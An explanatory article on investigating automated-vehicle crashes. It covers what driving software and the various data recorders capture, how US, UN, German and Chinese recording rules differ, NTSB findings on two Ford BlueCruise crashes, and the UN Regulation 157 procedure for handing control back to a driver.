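# Automated-vehicle crash investigation: what the system was processing, and how the occupant was meant to take back control

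## How automated driving works, and what an investigator needs to know

Automated-vehicle crash investigation is the study of collisions in which software was doing some or all of the driving. Police forces, safety boards, regulators and manufacturers measure tyre marks and crushed metal as they would after any crash, but they also need to establish what the software detected in the last seconds, what it decided, and what it commanded the brakes and steering to do. They must then determine who was responsible for watching the road or driving, which differs between cars and can change within a single trip.

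What the system was processing and how the occupant was meant to take back control are questions whose answers depend on each other. If a car's driver must supervise the software, its failure to register a stopped lorry is a known kind of limitation. In a driverless taxi, the software is the driver, so the same miss is the driver's failure.

### What the human has to do

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere, in all conditions). After a crash, the most important thing about a level is what it leaves the human to do.

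At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver must watch the road throughout and is responsible for noticing hazards. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public-education campaign, describes a person using such features as driving even with both feet off the pedals. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car does the whole driving task under set conditions. The person in the driver's seat is then a fallback user, who must resume driving when the system issues a takeover request. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes the duty as being available to take over. At Level 4, nobody in the car has any driving duty while the system is on. Engineers call the hardware and software that do the whole driving task at Levels 3 to 5 an automated driving system (ADS).

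Below Level 5, every system has an operational design domain, meaning the road types, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers intend it to work. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), a report on two crashes in 2024, describes in detail the limits of BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Hands-free driving works only on mapped highways with entrance and exit ramps and visible lane markings on both sides, at up to 80 mph. Both crashes happened on roads that qualified, so a crash inside the domain does not mean that the system could handle everything it might encounter there.

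An automation level applies to the feature in use, and one car may have features at several levels. In the Philadelphia crash, one of the two that the board examined, the Ford went from standby to hands-required mode and then, 86 seconds before impact, to hands-free mode. An investigator therefore needs to know which mode was active at the moment of the crash, from a record whose clock matches those of the other records.

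A car at any level may have automatic emergency braking, and SAE International places warnings outside the levels. At Levels 3 to 5, crash avoidance is part of the automated driving system's function. In a Level 2 car, the investigator may find two separate systems that could each have slowed the car, with different thresholds and different off switches. Ford, for example, let drivers turn off emergency braking and keep using BlueCruise.

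### One frame, from sensor to brake

*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tsai, Abrar and Hariri, 2026) describes the three conventional stages of driving software. Perception identifies what is around the car, planning chooses a path, and control turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. Carmakers keep much of what passes between these stages private. The developers of Autoware, an open-source driving system, publish theirs, so Autoware is a useful guide to what a log could contain.

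A frame is one instant's worth of sensor data. In a car closing on a stopped vehicle, each frame begins as a camera image and a set of radar echoes, and on some cars also laser range measurements from lidar. If the car discards this raw data, nobody can check later whether the hazard was visible to the sensors. The Fords were designed to save six forward images around a crash, one a second, each 120 by 160 pixels. From the images of the Philadelphia crash, NTSB could not establish whether the stopped car's rear lights were on.

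The software then searches the frame for objects and classifies them. The Autoware Foundation's *Planning* documents a data format that gives each object a probability that it exists and, separately, a class with its own probability. TIER IV, a company that develops Autoware, describes an obstacle by its state, shape and semantic class. Without a record of these results, an investigator can't tell from outside whether the software missed a van or mistook it for a road sign.

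Sensor fusion combines signals from sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar into one estimate of what is around the car. This estimate can hide a disagreement between sensors. In Philadelphia, the camera registered no threat at any point, yet the fused output listed a stationary vehicle in the last 0.4 seconds. NTSB inferred that probably only the radar had detected it. A log of each sensor's output before fusion would have shown which sensor detected the vehicle. Autoware's design leaves room for such a log, since Autoware Foundation lists radar objects as a separate input to perception.

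Tracking links detections from frame to frame, so that the system treats them as one object with an identity and a speed. Losing the track history matters because an object's classification can depend on it. Ford's software defines a stationary vehicle as one that its sensors have *never* interpreted as moving, so only the history distinguishes a car that braked to a halt in view of the sensors from one that was already standing there.

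The system next predicts where each object will go. ROS's *autoware_perception_msgs*, which lists Autoware's message formats for a common robotics toolkit, has separate entries for detected, tracked and predicted objects, and another for predicted paths. If nobody stores the predictions, it is hard for an investigator to tell a bad decision from a sensible one based on a bad prediction, such as that the car ahead was about to pull away.

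Planning uses all this to choose a path and a speed. It is useful to log the chosen plan and any rule that excluded braking. Control then sends commands to the brakes and steering, and an investigator needs a record of both the command and the response. Ford's module stored only the command. It recorded a request for a collision warning within the last 0.2 seconds before the Philadelphia impact, but no one knows whether the car sounded the warning.

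The recording rate also matters. Ford's module took five readings a second, so a car traveling at 72 mph would cover about 21 feet between readings.

### Systems with no readable middle

*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures (2026)* compares this chain with a newer end-to-end design, in which a single learned module replaces the separate stages and turns sensor data into a driving decision. An end-to-end system has fewer components, and it may have no object list, class labels or confidence value to log. Investigators can pinpoint which stage of a modular system malfunctioned, but according to *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), the origin of an error is difficult to identify without intermediate outputs.

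Some designers add readable outputs, such as a map of occupied space or a written description of the scene. These show what can be extracted from the model, but they don't establish what the model used to choose its path.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) tried to examine a driving model's internal activity directly. Their small research model takes one front camera image, four seconds of the car's past motion and a route instruction (straight, left or right). It generates 50 possible paths for the next five seconds, scores each and selects the best. The team then trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

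Groups of these features matched the route instruction in 98.3% of scenes. That match is less informative for an investigator than it seems, because the instruction was one of the inputs. The camera image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and for another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs. However, when the team edited a green traffic light to red, particular features shifted and the chosen path changed from driving on to stopping.

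The study's weak point is the link between features and braking. The team amplified features that had responded to red lights, stop signs or pedestrians, and checked whether braking changed in the expected direction. It did in 61% of cases, with a correlation of 0.172. That link is too weak to support a claim about why a particular car failed to brake. The tests were also open-loop, meaning that the model's choices did not move a car or affect what the camera recorded next. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) reports that learned correlations with no causal basis frequently affect the predictions of end-to-end models, so even a feature that an investigator interprets correctly could reflect a coincidence in the training data.

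The candidate paths and their scores are more practical to keep. In one of Gagvani and colleagues' examples, the model selected a path that accelerated into a junction at a red light. A corrected scoring step selected a path that kept the vehicle stationary from the same 50 candidates, so that option was already among them. A log of candidates and scores would show an investigator whether a system never generated a stopping path or generated one and ranked it too low.

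### Four places to look

After a real crash, the investigator has whatever data the car saved. This data may be in four main places, which the law treats very differently.

The event data recorder (EDR), usually part of the airbag module, stores a few seconds of speed, braking, steering and restraint data around a crash. In the Fords, it covered the five seconds before impact, recording speed and brake status five times a second and steering angle ten times a second. It also recorded whether emergency braking was on and whether the car had requested it. It recorded nothing about objects outside the car.

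A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) mainly helps an investigator establish whether the human or the system was driving. It records when automated driving was on, when the system issued a takeover request and what happened next. UN rules of 2026 add data on the scene around a crash. No US rule required the Level 2 Fords to have anything comparable.

The manufacturer's own modules come closest to showing what the software was doing. Ford's BlueCruise module should keep two seconds of data before a crash, including the distance to the vehicle ahead, its type, the system's confidence and any braking request. A separate module stores five seconds of the driver's gaze direction. Ford had to retrieve and decrypt the contents for NTSB, so investigators depend on the manufacturer for this data. The module can also fail to record. In the report's other crash, in San Antonio, the BlueCruise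 module recorded nothing, perhaps because the impact cut its power.

Telematics, the data that a car sends wirelessly to its manufacturer, can cover the minutes before a crash, not just the seconds, but with gaps. One Ford programme took a reading every second on approved highways, but its data stopped five and a half minutes before the San Antonio crash and did not include the Philadelphia trip. Another covered a random selection of cars and sent data only when a driver-monitoring value changed. It still supplied the driving modes and distraction alerts in the minutes before both crashes, which the airbag module could not.

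### A car that brakes late

Suppose a car is driving itself at 62 mph at night, and a van has broken down in its lane. NTSB calculates that a car at that speed needs about 45 metres (146 feet) to stop with full braking on a dry, level road. The car starts braking 20 metres from the van, roughly 0.7 seconds away at that speed, and hits it. The event data recorder shows a steady speed, then three or four readings with the brakes on.

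That trace fits at least four explanations, and telling them apart takes data from further up the chain.

| Explanation | What a full log would contain | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The software did not detect the van | The van in the raw image or radar echoes, but no matching entry in the object list until late | A log with room for only one object, which another car was filling |
| It detected the van but misclassified it | An entry in the right place with the wrong type or motion, such as an overhead sign or a moving car | A default label that the software writes when it has found nothing |
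| It detected the van with too little confidence | A correct entry with a confidence value below the braking threshold | A confidence value that is zero in every row |
| It detected the van but something suppressed braking | A confident entry, then no request, or a request that a design rule, a setting or the driver's override blocked | Missing data on whether the car carried out a request |

Every entry in the last column has a counterpart in the module data from the Philadelphia crash, in which the Ford hit a stopped Hyundai at about 72 mph. At 2.0 and 1.8 seconds before impact, the log records a moving vehicle 71 metres ahead and well to the right, probably a car that had just swerved around the Hyundai. The module stores only the lead vehicle, so the log cannot show whether the software was also tracking the Hyundai at that point. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, the log shows "No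 vehicle" with "Moving" beside it. "Moving" is only the default value when there is no vehicle to report, but someone without the key to the data could mistake it for a misclassification.

At 0.4 seconds a stationary vehicle appears, 15 metres away, with a confidence of 0, when emergency braking requires 5. NTSB attributed the absence of emergency braking to that low confidence. That is the natural reading, but the zero is weak evidence by itself because every row has the same value, including those with no vehicle in them.

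Suppression also applied, but in a different system, the adaptive cruise control. Ford designed it not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, because the company feared sudden braking for signs and bridge supports that the sensors mistook for cars. At 72 mph, the cruise control would have held its speed even if it had correctly detected the stationary vehicle. Two of the four explanations therefore apply to the same crash, one to each system that might have braked. Investigators learned of the cruise-control rule from Ford. It does not appear in the crash data, and the owner's manual does not specifically mention it, so an inquiry limited to the car's own records would have missed it.

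## What the law requires a car to record

The most useful data from the Philadelphia crash came from modules that Ford had chosen to fit. The law requires much less, and the requirements depend on where a manufacturer sells the car and on the car's level of automation. Event data recorders mostly record speed, pedal use, seat belts and airbags, as if a person had been driving. In 2017 Germany added a requirement to record whether the driver or the software was in control, and newer Chinese and UN rules also cover the car's surroundings.

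### Speed, pedals and airbags

The US rule, Part 563 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, does not require manufacturers to fit an event data recorder. If they fit one, as nearly all do, it must meet a minimum standard. A change of speed of at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds triggers a recording. The recorder then keeps the previous five seconds of speed, accelerator position and brake status, at two readings a second, along with data on seat belts, airbags and the severity of the impact. Part 563 requires no automation data, so a recorder can comply without storing whether adaptive cruise control, lane centring or an automated driving system was on.

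NHTSA amended the rule in December 2024 to require 20 seconds of pre-crash data at ten readings a second, and at that time gave most manufacturers until 1 September 2027 to comply. A car at 62 mph covers about 140 metres in five seconds and 550 in twenty, so the longer record could capture a lane change or earlier braking that a five-second record would miss. The amendment did not add any automation data.

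*UN Regulation No 160* (2021) sets the equivalent standard for cars and vans in countries that apply the vehicle rules of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It has a similar speed threshold, which applies to sideways as well as forward motion. A recording also starts when an airbag fires, or when the car deploys an external device to protect pedestrians, such as a pop-up bonnet. The recorder must have room for at least three events, and it must not be possible to switch it off. It locks any event in which an airbag fired so that later impacts cannot overwrite it.

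These triggers can miss collisions with pedestrians, which matter a great deal for driverless taxis. If an 1,800 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 40 km/h, the impact itself slows the car by less than 2 km/h. The recorder may store nothing unless the car also deploys a pop-up bonnet or similar device, which Regulation 160 does not require manufacturers to fit.

Regulation 160 requires more data on driver assistance than Part 563 does. Twice a second for the last five seconds before a crash, the car must record whether automatic emergency braking was warning, braking, faulty, off or inactive. Adaptive cruise control and several categories of automated steering have similar fields, so an investigator could tell that a Level 2 car was steering itself. These requirements apply only to equipment the car has, and the steering categories are already out of date. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website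 that tracks international vehicle rule-making, summarises a British paper from May 2026 on the problem. Authorities can now approve three of those categories only as part of a driver control assistance system, the UN's term for a Level 2 system. The UK suggested a single field for that system's status.

The car that starts braking 20 metres from the van would hit it about 0.8 seconds later at roughly 46 mph, assuming full braking from the first instant. A recorder that meets Regulation 160 would store a steady 62 mph, then about 56, then 46. Its brake field could still read "off" throughout, because UNECE defines that field by whether someone pressed the pedal. Braking by software may show up only as a loss of speed, or in the separate field for emergency braking.

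The rules also allow imprecise timing. A reading labelled as one second before the crash can come from any point between 1.1 seconds before the crash and the crash itself, an interval longer than the whole braking phase.

### What privacy rules leave out

Regulation 160 excludes the vehicle identification number and associated vehicle details, the car's location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the crash. Its definition of event data also excludes audio and video. The EU, which has required recorders in all new cars since July 2024, forbids them to store anything that could identify the individual vehicle or its owner. This allows researchers to study large numbers of crashes without building a record of people's movements.

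The missing time is a bigger problem for an investigator than the missing vehicle identity, because an investigator who takes the recorder out of a wrecked car already knows which car it is. The recorder reports how many times the car had been switched on at the time of the crash and at the time of the download, so a small difference between the two counts suggests that the recorded event was recent. But an investigator can't use the counts to align the recorder's last five seconds with a takeover request that another module logged at 22:58:31.

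A planned revision of Regulation 160 might help. The draft that GlobalAutoRegs describes adds a "Pre-Event Synchronization Timer" and data from blind-spot monitors and driver-attention warnings. It would also let emergency braking trigger a recording, even without a collision. The change would reach cars slowly, because countries could not refuse approvals under older versions until September 2031 and would have to keep accepting some until September 2033.

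The expert group drafting the rules, chaired by the US, the Netherlands and Japan, has been divided over how often a car should record. Regulators wanted to go from two readings a second to ten to help reconstruct crashes. Manufacturers opposed the increase because of the work needed to implement it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group adopted ten in March 2026, but the site's summary of notes from June lists recording rates as unsettled again.

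In September, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) argued for recording yaw rate, the speed at which a car rotates, ten times a second. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the higher rate would cut the uncertainty in timing from 500 milliseconds to 100 and make a loss of control easier to reconstruct. The same improvement in timing would narrow the stretch of road where the late-braking car could have begun braking from 14 metres to about 3.

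The length of the record matters too. A UK Department for Transport paper, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, describes the driver alerts in a crash that NTSB investigated. The first stage of the alert lasted five seconds, the second lasted eight, and the third was an instruction to the driver to put their hands on the wheel. A recorder that kept only the five seconds before that instruction would have missed the entire first stage.

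### A record of who was driving

Germany's parliament added section 63a to the Road Traffic Act in 2017, when it legalised cars that drive themselves but can ask the driver to take back control. The car must store its satellite position and the time whenever control passes between driver and system, the system asks the driver to take over, or the system develops a fault. The data are normally kept for six months, or three years if the car was in an accident.

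Section 63a requires the time and place that Regulation 160 excludes, because the German rule exists partly to settle claims. After an accident, the car's keeper must arrange for third parties to receive the data if they need it to pursue or defend a legal claim. An undated record would be of little use to them, since the dispute may depend on who had control at a particular moment.

UN Regulation 157, which UNECE's member governments adopted in 2020 for automated lane-keeping systems, turned the idea into an international requirement for a DSSAD. These are Level 3 systems for motorways and similar roads. The recorder must log:

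- activation of the system, and deactivation, with the means that the driver used
- takeover requests, with the reason, such as a planned end of the route section, a system failure or an unavailable driver
- any reduction or suppression of the driver's steering or pedal input
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre, and the start of a minimal risk manoeuvre
- detected collisions and triggers of the event data recorder
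- severe failures of the system or the vehicle

The drafters later added lane changes, including those the system aborts. Each entry includes a date, a time to the nearest second and, where it applies, a reason. The investigator must also be able to identify the software version, which matters if the manufacturer has updated the car since the crash.

Regulation 157 leaves the storage period to national law. A note in the text equates 2,500 entries with about six months of use, and when the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest ones. The data must survive a severe crash test and remain retrievable even if the car has lost its main power supply.

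Suppose the car in the late-braking example had such a system. Its log might look like this invented one:

| Time | Event | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 22:41:07 | System activated | |
| 22:58:31 | Emergency manoeuvre started | |
| 22:58:32 | Collision detected, event data recorder triggered | |
| 22:58:32 | Takeover request | System failure |

An investigator can establish from these four lines that the software had been driving for more than 17 minutes and did not ask the driver to take over until after the collision. If the driver had overridden the system, the record would contain another line. These facts settle much of the dispute over responsibility.

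The log contains no record of the van. It would be identical whether the software had missed the van, mistaken it for an overhead sign, or detected it with too little confidence to brake. The time between braking and impact is also uncertain, because the timestamps are in whole seconds and both events could fall within the same second.

### Recording the scene

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted broader rules for automated driving systems at its session of 22–26 June 2026. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) cites the announcement of 24 June. Because countries belong to two different treaties, there are two texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and a Global Technical Regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as No. 26. The UN Regulation covers cars, buses and lorries, and GlobalAutoRegs also lists two categories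 of light vehicle.

Every vehicle under the new Regulation must have a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD), according to UN News (2026). Its recording provisions grew out of guidance that the World Forum endorsed in June 2025 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)*, 2025). The drafters then moved the guidance into annexes of the two texts and revised the details until June 2026.

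The guidance combines two kinds of record. GlobalAutoRegs describes a list of time-stamped events, much like the one in Regulation 157, that includes activation, deactivation, departures from the operational design domain, and what the system did when it could not continue. A collision or other trigger also starts a time series, which records the vehicle's motion and information from its sensors repeatedly over a short period.

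The time series includes pictures. The draft had left open whether to require them, but in April 2026 the recorder group agreed to make them compulsory. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which summarises the correction, gives an interval from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. GlobalAutoRegs lists the same correction to the Global Technical Regulation. The UN working party on automated vehicles approved the change in May.

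At 62 mph, seven seconds of recording covers about 195 metres, so an investigator could look for the van in images taken well before the car needed to start braking. The van might not be recognisable in them, however. *DSSAD image resolution for ADS incident investigation* (Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo, 2026), an abstract for a talk in Stuttgart the day after UNECE's announcement, describes the resolution needed for an investigation as still under debate. Low resolution can leave questions unanswered, as Ford's tiny images from Philadelphia did with the stopped car's lights.

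Images are most useful when combined with the software's record of what it detected. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026) records that the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK jointly proposed wording on "detected objects" in February 2026, and the recorder group approved definitions that month. An investigator with both the images and the list of detected objects could probably tell whether the software missed a van or misclassified it, but neither would be enough alone.

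End-to-end systems complicate this because they may have no object list to store. The European Commission submitted a separate proposal for them in March 2025 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2025). For such a system, the camera images could be the only readable evidence of what lay ahead, but they would not show how the model interpreted them.

The draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls for data to be retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard, whether the manufacturer stores the data in the car or elsewhere. If the car has controls for manual driving, its own display should also show when the system was activated and deactivated, but data-protection rules may restrict access to the times. A police officer at the roadside might then learn that someone had used the system, but not whether it was on at the moment of impact.

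It is less certain that the recorded data will survive a crash. In February the recorder group agreed on wording about power and communication failures. A failure of this kind may have left Ford's module in San Antonio empty. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group had not settled whether the storage should resist fire.

### When and where the new rules apply

No car has to meet Regulation 185 yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the countries in the 1958 vehicle agreement object, the Regulation will enter into force at the end of that period, on or about 30 January 2027. A country can accept the Regulation but decline to apply it from that date. UN News expected it to enter into force about a month after its adoption, but the formal treaty process takes longer.

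The Global Technical Regulation works through a different treaty, from 1998, whose members include the United States and China. It does not bind manufacturers directly. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to start its own process to adopt all or part of the text, and can notify the World Forum if it decides it cannot do so. American support for the text in Geneva therefore does not oblige a US robotaxi company to record anything.

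Neither text covers Level 2 cars, however capable their steering. The European Transport Safety Council raised the issue of recorders for these cars with the UN's driver-assistance group in September 2025, and the NTSB has pressed for automation data in the US. For now, a Level 2 car in a fatal crash may legally preserve far less data about its software than a driverless shuttle in a minor collision would under the new rules.

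### Disputes over what should trigger a recording

A recorder with limited memory needs a rule for which moments to keep. In addition to collisions, the obvious trigger, the European Commission proposed one based on time to collision, the seconds left before impact if speeds and directions do not change. GlobalAutoRegs lists papers on this trigger from the Commission, the engineering body SAE and the manufacturers' associations OICA and CLEPA, all from autumn 2025.

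Such a trigger would capture near misses, which are far more common than crashes and may reveal the same fault before anyone is hurt. But choosing the threshold is difficult, because ordinary traffic regularly brings cars within a few seconds of each other, and a sensitive trigger would fill the memory with uneventful driving. The car also has to detect the other vehicle to calculate a time to collision. If the software never detected the van, it would not record a near miss caused by that failure.

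By March 2026 the recorder group had put near misses in the second phase of its work. According to notes summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, members still wanted to clarify the concepts and what recording near misses would contribute to safety.

A 40-tonne lorry that hits a stationary 1.5-tonne car at 80 km/h slows by only about 3 km/h. A recorder in the lorry that used the threshold for cars would miss this crash, which could easily kill the people in the car. The UN rules on recorders for heavy vehicles use other triggers, including sudden deceleration, the activation of safety systems and the vehicle's last stop.

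In a May 2026 paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), OICA and CLEPA argued that these are unreliable signs of a crash and that the resulting data might come from a period well away from the collision. They considered sudden deceleration too sensitive a trigger for a system that must keep time series for several months. They preferred to combine collision detection with either an optional signal from the airbag system or a new, independent trigger. However, an airbag signal is unavailable on a lorry without airbags, and detecting the collision directly is hardest in the unequal impacts that make a special rule necessary. The manufacturers have a good case against the old triggers, but their alternative needs testing on those impacts.

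### Monitoring safety or assigning blame

Some of these disagreements are about what the recorder is for. In 2022 the UN working party agreed that its main purposes were to monitor overall safety performance and to identify when the automated system was in control. GlobalAutoRegs' *Review of the existing national / regional activities* (2022) notes that the working party accepted other uses of the data, including for liability, but did not make them the goal.

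That choice fits the design of the 2026 rules, which rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety case, its safety management and its reports once the vehicles are in use, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) explains. A regulator can learn from thousands of imperfect records across a fleet, but a court deciding one claim needs the relevant few seconds from one car, with reliable timestamps and a clear account of who has had access to the data.

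The two purposes overlap a good deal. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research company TRL, lists secure storage, a defined retention period and standardised access for authorised parties among the emerging UN expectations, and a court would want the same things. The purposes conflict more over privacy. The position and time data that Germany requires are useful in a lawsuit because they identify a particular journey, and the EU keeps them out of event data recorders for the same reason.

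### China's standard and the IEEE's

China's mandatory standard for automated-driving recorders, GB 44497-2024, took effect on 1 January 2026, a year before Regulation 185 can take effect. It covers the driving environment as well as the automated system's operation and the vehicle's motion, so its scope is closer to the 2026 UN rules than to Regulation 157. China's representative told the working party in January 2026 that the wider automated-driving rules China is developing build on the draft Global Technical Regulation and add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

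IEEE 1616.1-2023 is a voluntary standard for data storage in Level 3 to 5 vehicles, published by the international engineering association IEEE. A manufacturer can use it to design a recorder, and a regulator could adopt it by reference, but it creates no legal duty by itself. An investigator therefore cannot assume that a car has a recorder that meets it.

### The late-braking car again

The table compares what each mandatory rule would preserve if it applied to the car that hit the van. Manufacturers can exceed any of these minimums, as Ford did with its speed readings. None of the recorders would show a design rule like the one that kept Ford's cruise control, when traveling at high speed, from slowing for stationary vehicles. An investigator needs the manufacturer's engineering documents to find such a rule.

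| Rule | Was the software driving? | When did braking start? | Did the software detect the van? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 563, five seconds | No data required | Within about half a second, from the loss of speed | No data required |
| Part 563, amended to 20 seconds | No data required | Within about a tenth of a second | No data required |
| UN Regulation 160 | Status of cruise control and assisted steering only | Half a second at best, with a separate field for emergency braking | No direct evidence, though an emergency-braking warning would suggest that it detected something |
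| Section 63a, Germany | Yes, with time and place | No data required | No data required |
| UN Regulation 157 | Yes, with time and reasons | To the nearest second, if the system logged an emergency manoeuvre | No object data required |
| UN rules of 2026 | Yes | From the time series of the vehicle's motion | Probably, by comparing the images with the detected objects |
| GB 44497-2024, China | Yes | From the vehicle-motion data | Possibly, from the data on the driving environment |

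## What the rules require when a car hands back control

In the invented log of the late-braking car, the takeover request came after the collision. That order alone does not break the rules for Level 3 cars. Under UN rules, a takeover request is for ending automated driving when the driver has time to take over, and the software must handle sudden hazards itself. Before calling a request late or missing, an investigator must work out whether the car faced a sudden hazard or an event that left time for a handover.

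### Ten seconds, then a stop

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out the procedure for motorway systems. It applies on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to it. The original version capped the speed at 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, provided the car can change lanes by itself during a minimal risk manoeuvre, the stop it makes when nobody takes over.

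Manufacturers must declare which situations will make their system issue a takeover request, which the UN calls a "transition demand". Some are planned events, such as the motorway exit on the driver's route. Unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching emergency vehicle and a load falling from a lorry. The system must also issue a request as soon as it detects a failure that stops it from meeting the Regulation's requirements.

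The person in the driver's seat can also trigger a request to take back control by unbuckling the seat belt, leaving the seat for more than a second, using the indicator or pressing a pedal firmly. A fault in the data recorder triggers one too, because the system may operate only while the recorder is working. A request in the log therefore does not prove there was danger on the road, and the investigator needs the reason stored with it.

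The request to take back control must combine a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both. It must include a picture of hands and a steering wheel, and a status indicator near the driver's line of sight must change, for instance by flashing or turning another colour. The car must also suspend films and other distractions on its own screens, though this doesn't stop a driver from using a phone or reading a book.

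Within four seconds of asking the driver to take over, the system must make its warning stronger and include something the driver can feel. Meanwhile, it keeps driving and may slow down, but it may not normally stop. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the minimal risk manoeuvre can begin no sooner than ten seconds after the request.

During the manoeuvre the system should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s², roughly half of what a car can manage on a dry road. It may brake harder for a moment to jolt the driver into paying attention, or after a severe failure. It switches on the hazard lights and stops the car where the risk is lowest. That could be the hard shoulder, but if the car cannot safely change lanes, it stops in its own lane. The system then switches off, and the driver must restart the car before using the system again.

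At 130 km/h a car covers 36.1 metres every second, or 361 metres in ten seconds. Stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, so a car that then brakes at 4 m/s² travels another 163 metres before it stops, which takes 9 seconds.

| Time since the request | What happens if the driver does nothing | Distance covered from 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Visual signal with sound or vibration; the car's screens stop showing anything unrelated to driving | 0 m |
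| 4 seconds at the latest | Stronger warning that the driver can feel | 144 m |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Minimal risk manoeuvre begins, with hazard lights | 361 m |
| About 19 seconds | Car is stationary | 524 m |

From 60 km/h, the limit in the original Regulation, the same sequence takes 14 seconds and about 200 metres.

The manoeuvre may begin without the ten-second wait only after a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, such as a loss of power. If a log shows a shorter wait, the investigator should look for an entry recording such a failure.

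### A motorway exit and a stopped car

This sequence suits a planned exit well. The system must make the request early enough for the car to stop before the exit if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, that means at least 524 metres before the exit, or 687 metres if the manufacturer chooses gentler braking at 2 m/s². A car that follows a map can easily make the request that early.

Suppose a car swerves out of the lane and reveals a stationary vehicle 100 metres ahead, much as happened in Philadelphia. At 130 km/h, the automated car would reach it in 2.8 seconds, before the deadline for even the stronger warning. To stop in time, it would have to start braking at 6.5 m/s² immediately.

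Regulation 157 treats this as an imminent collision risk, meaning that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid a collision. The system must then carry out an emergency manoeuvre by itself, braking fully if necessary, and may also steer around the obstacle. NTSB's stopping distance for a dry road implies that the car would need about 76 metres to stop from 130 km/h. That leaves roughly two-thirds of a second for the software and brakes to respond. On a wet road that allowed braking at only 5 m/s², the car would still be doing about 63 km/h when it hit the vehicle.

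To make such emergencies rarer, UNECE ties a system's top speed to how far ahead it can reliably recognise a target. For 130 km/h the minimum is 150 metres. Braking from that speed at 5 m/s² takes 130 metres, so the system has about half a second to start. Even the full 150 metres would give the driver only 4.2 seconds, which is hardly enough to help. The system must also be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any operating speed, and it must slow down when rain or poor visibility shortens its range.

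Once the danger has passed, the system keeps driving. A log can therefore correctly show hard braking and no takeover request. If the late-braking car had a Regulation 157 system, the breach to investigate would be its failure to stop for the van.

Roadworks are more awkward than either case. If the lane markings run out and the system detects this only 150 metres beforehand, it must issue a request at once. At a steady 130 km/h, however, the car would reach the unmarked stretch almost six seconds before the minimal risk manoeuvre could begin. The system can slow the car to gain time, but until the driver responds, it may have to drive in the conditions that prompted the request.

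### What counts as taking over

The Regulation is meant to distinguish a driver who intends to take control from one who bumps the wheel with a knee. A driver can switch the system off with a dedicated control, which must guard against accidental use, for example by requiring a double press. Steering also ends automated driving if the driver is holding the wheel and turns it with enough force for long enough. The manufacturer sets the force and duration thresholds and must vary them according to whether the driver appears attentive.

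Braking or accelerating switches the system off only if the driver is also holding the wheel. A driver who brakes with both hands off the wheel overrides the car's speed control and triggers a takeover request, but the software keeps steering. An event data recorder would show that the brake pedal was pressed, which someone could easily mistake for a completed takeover.

Taking back control is easier while a request is under way, because the driver only has to take hold of the wheel and appear attentive. One sign of attention is enough, such as looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors or turning the head towards the driving task.

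In an emergency manoeuvre, the system may delay the handover until the risk of collision has passed. It may also weaken or ignore a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision. After the handover, the car must not automatically switch to a Level 2 mode that keeps steering or controlling its speed. It may fade out its steering support, and emergency braking stays available.

### How the car judges that someone is available

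A sleeping driver can't respond to a takeover request, so the car must check throughout the journey that the driver is available. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs have each shown otherwise in the last 30 seconds. UNECE's examples of these signs are blinking, eye closure, deliberate head or body movements, and use of the car's controls. If the signs are missing, the car must immediately give a distinctive warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request.

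Suppose a driver falls asleep just after passing the check, and the system uses all the time these limits allow. The system could take 30 seconds to detect this and spend another 15 on the warning. After a further ten-second wait and nine seconds of braking, the car would stop, 64 seconds and just over two kilometres after the driver fell asleep. A system may react sooner, and it must still drive safely in the meantime.

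None of the example signs requires the person to watch the road. Someone watching a film still blinks and moves, so they can pass the test, as the designers of a Level 3 system intend. The test shows that someone is there to be asked to take back control, but it does not measure how much that person knows about the traffic.

### Cars that the driver must supervise

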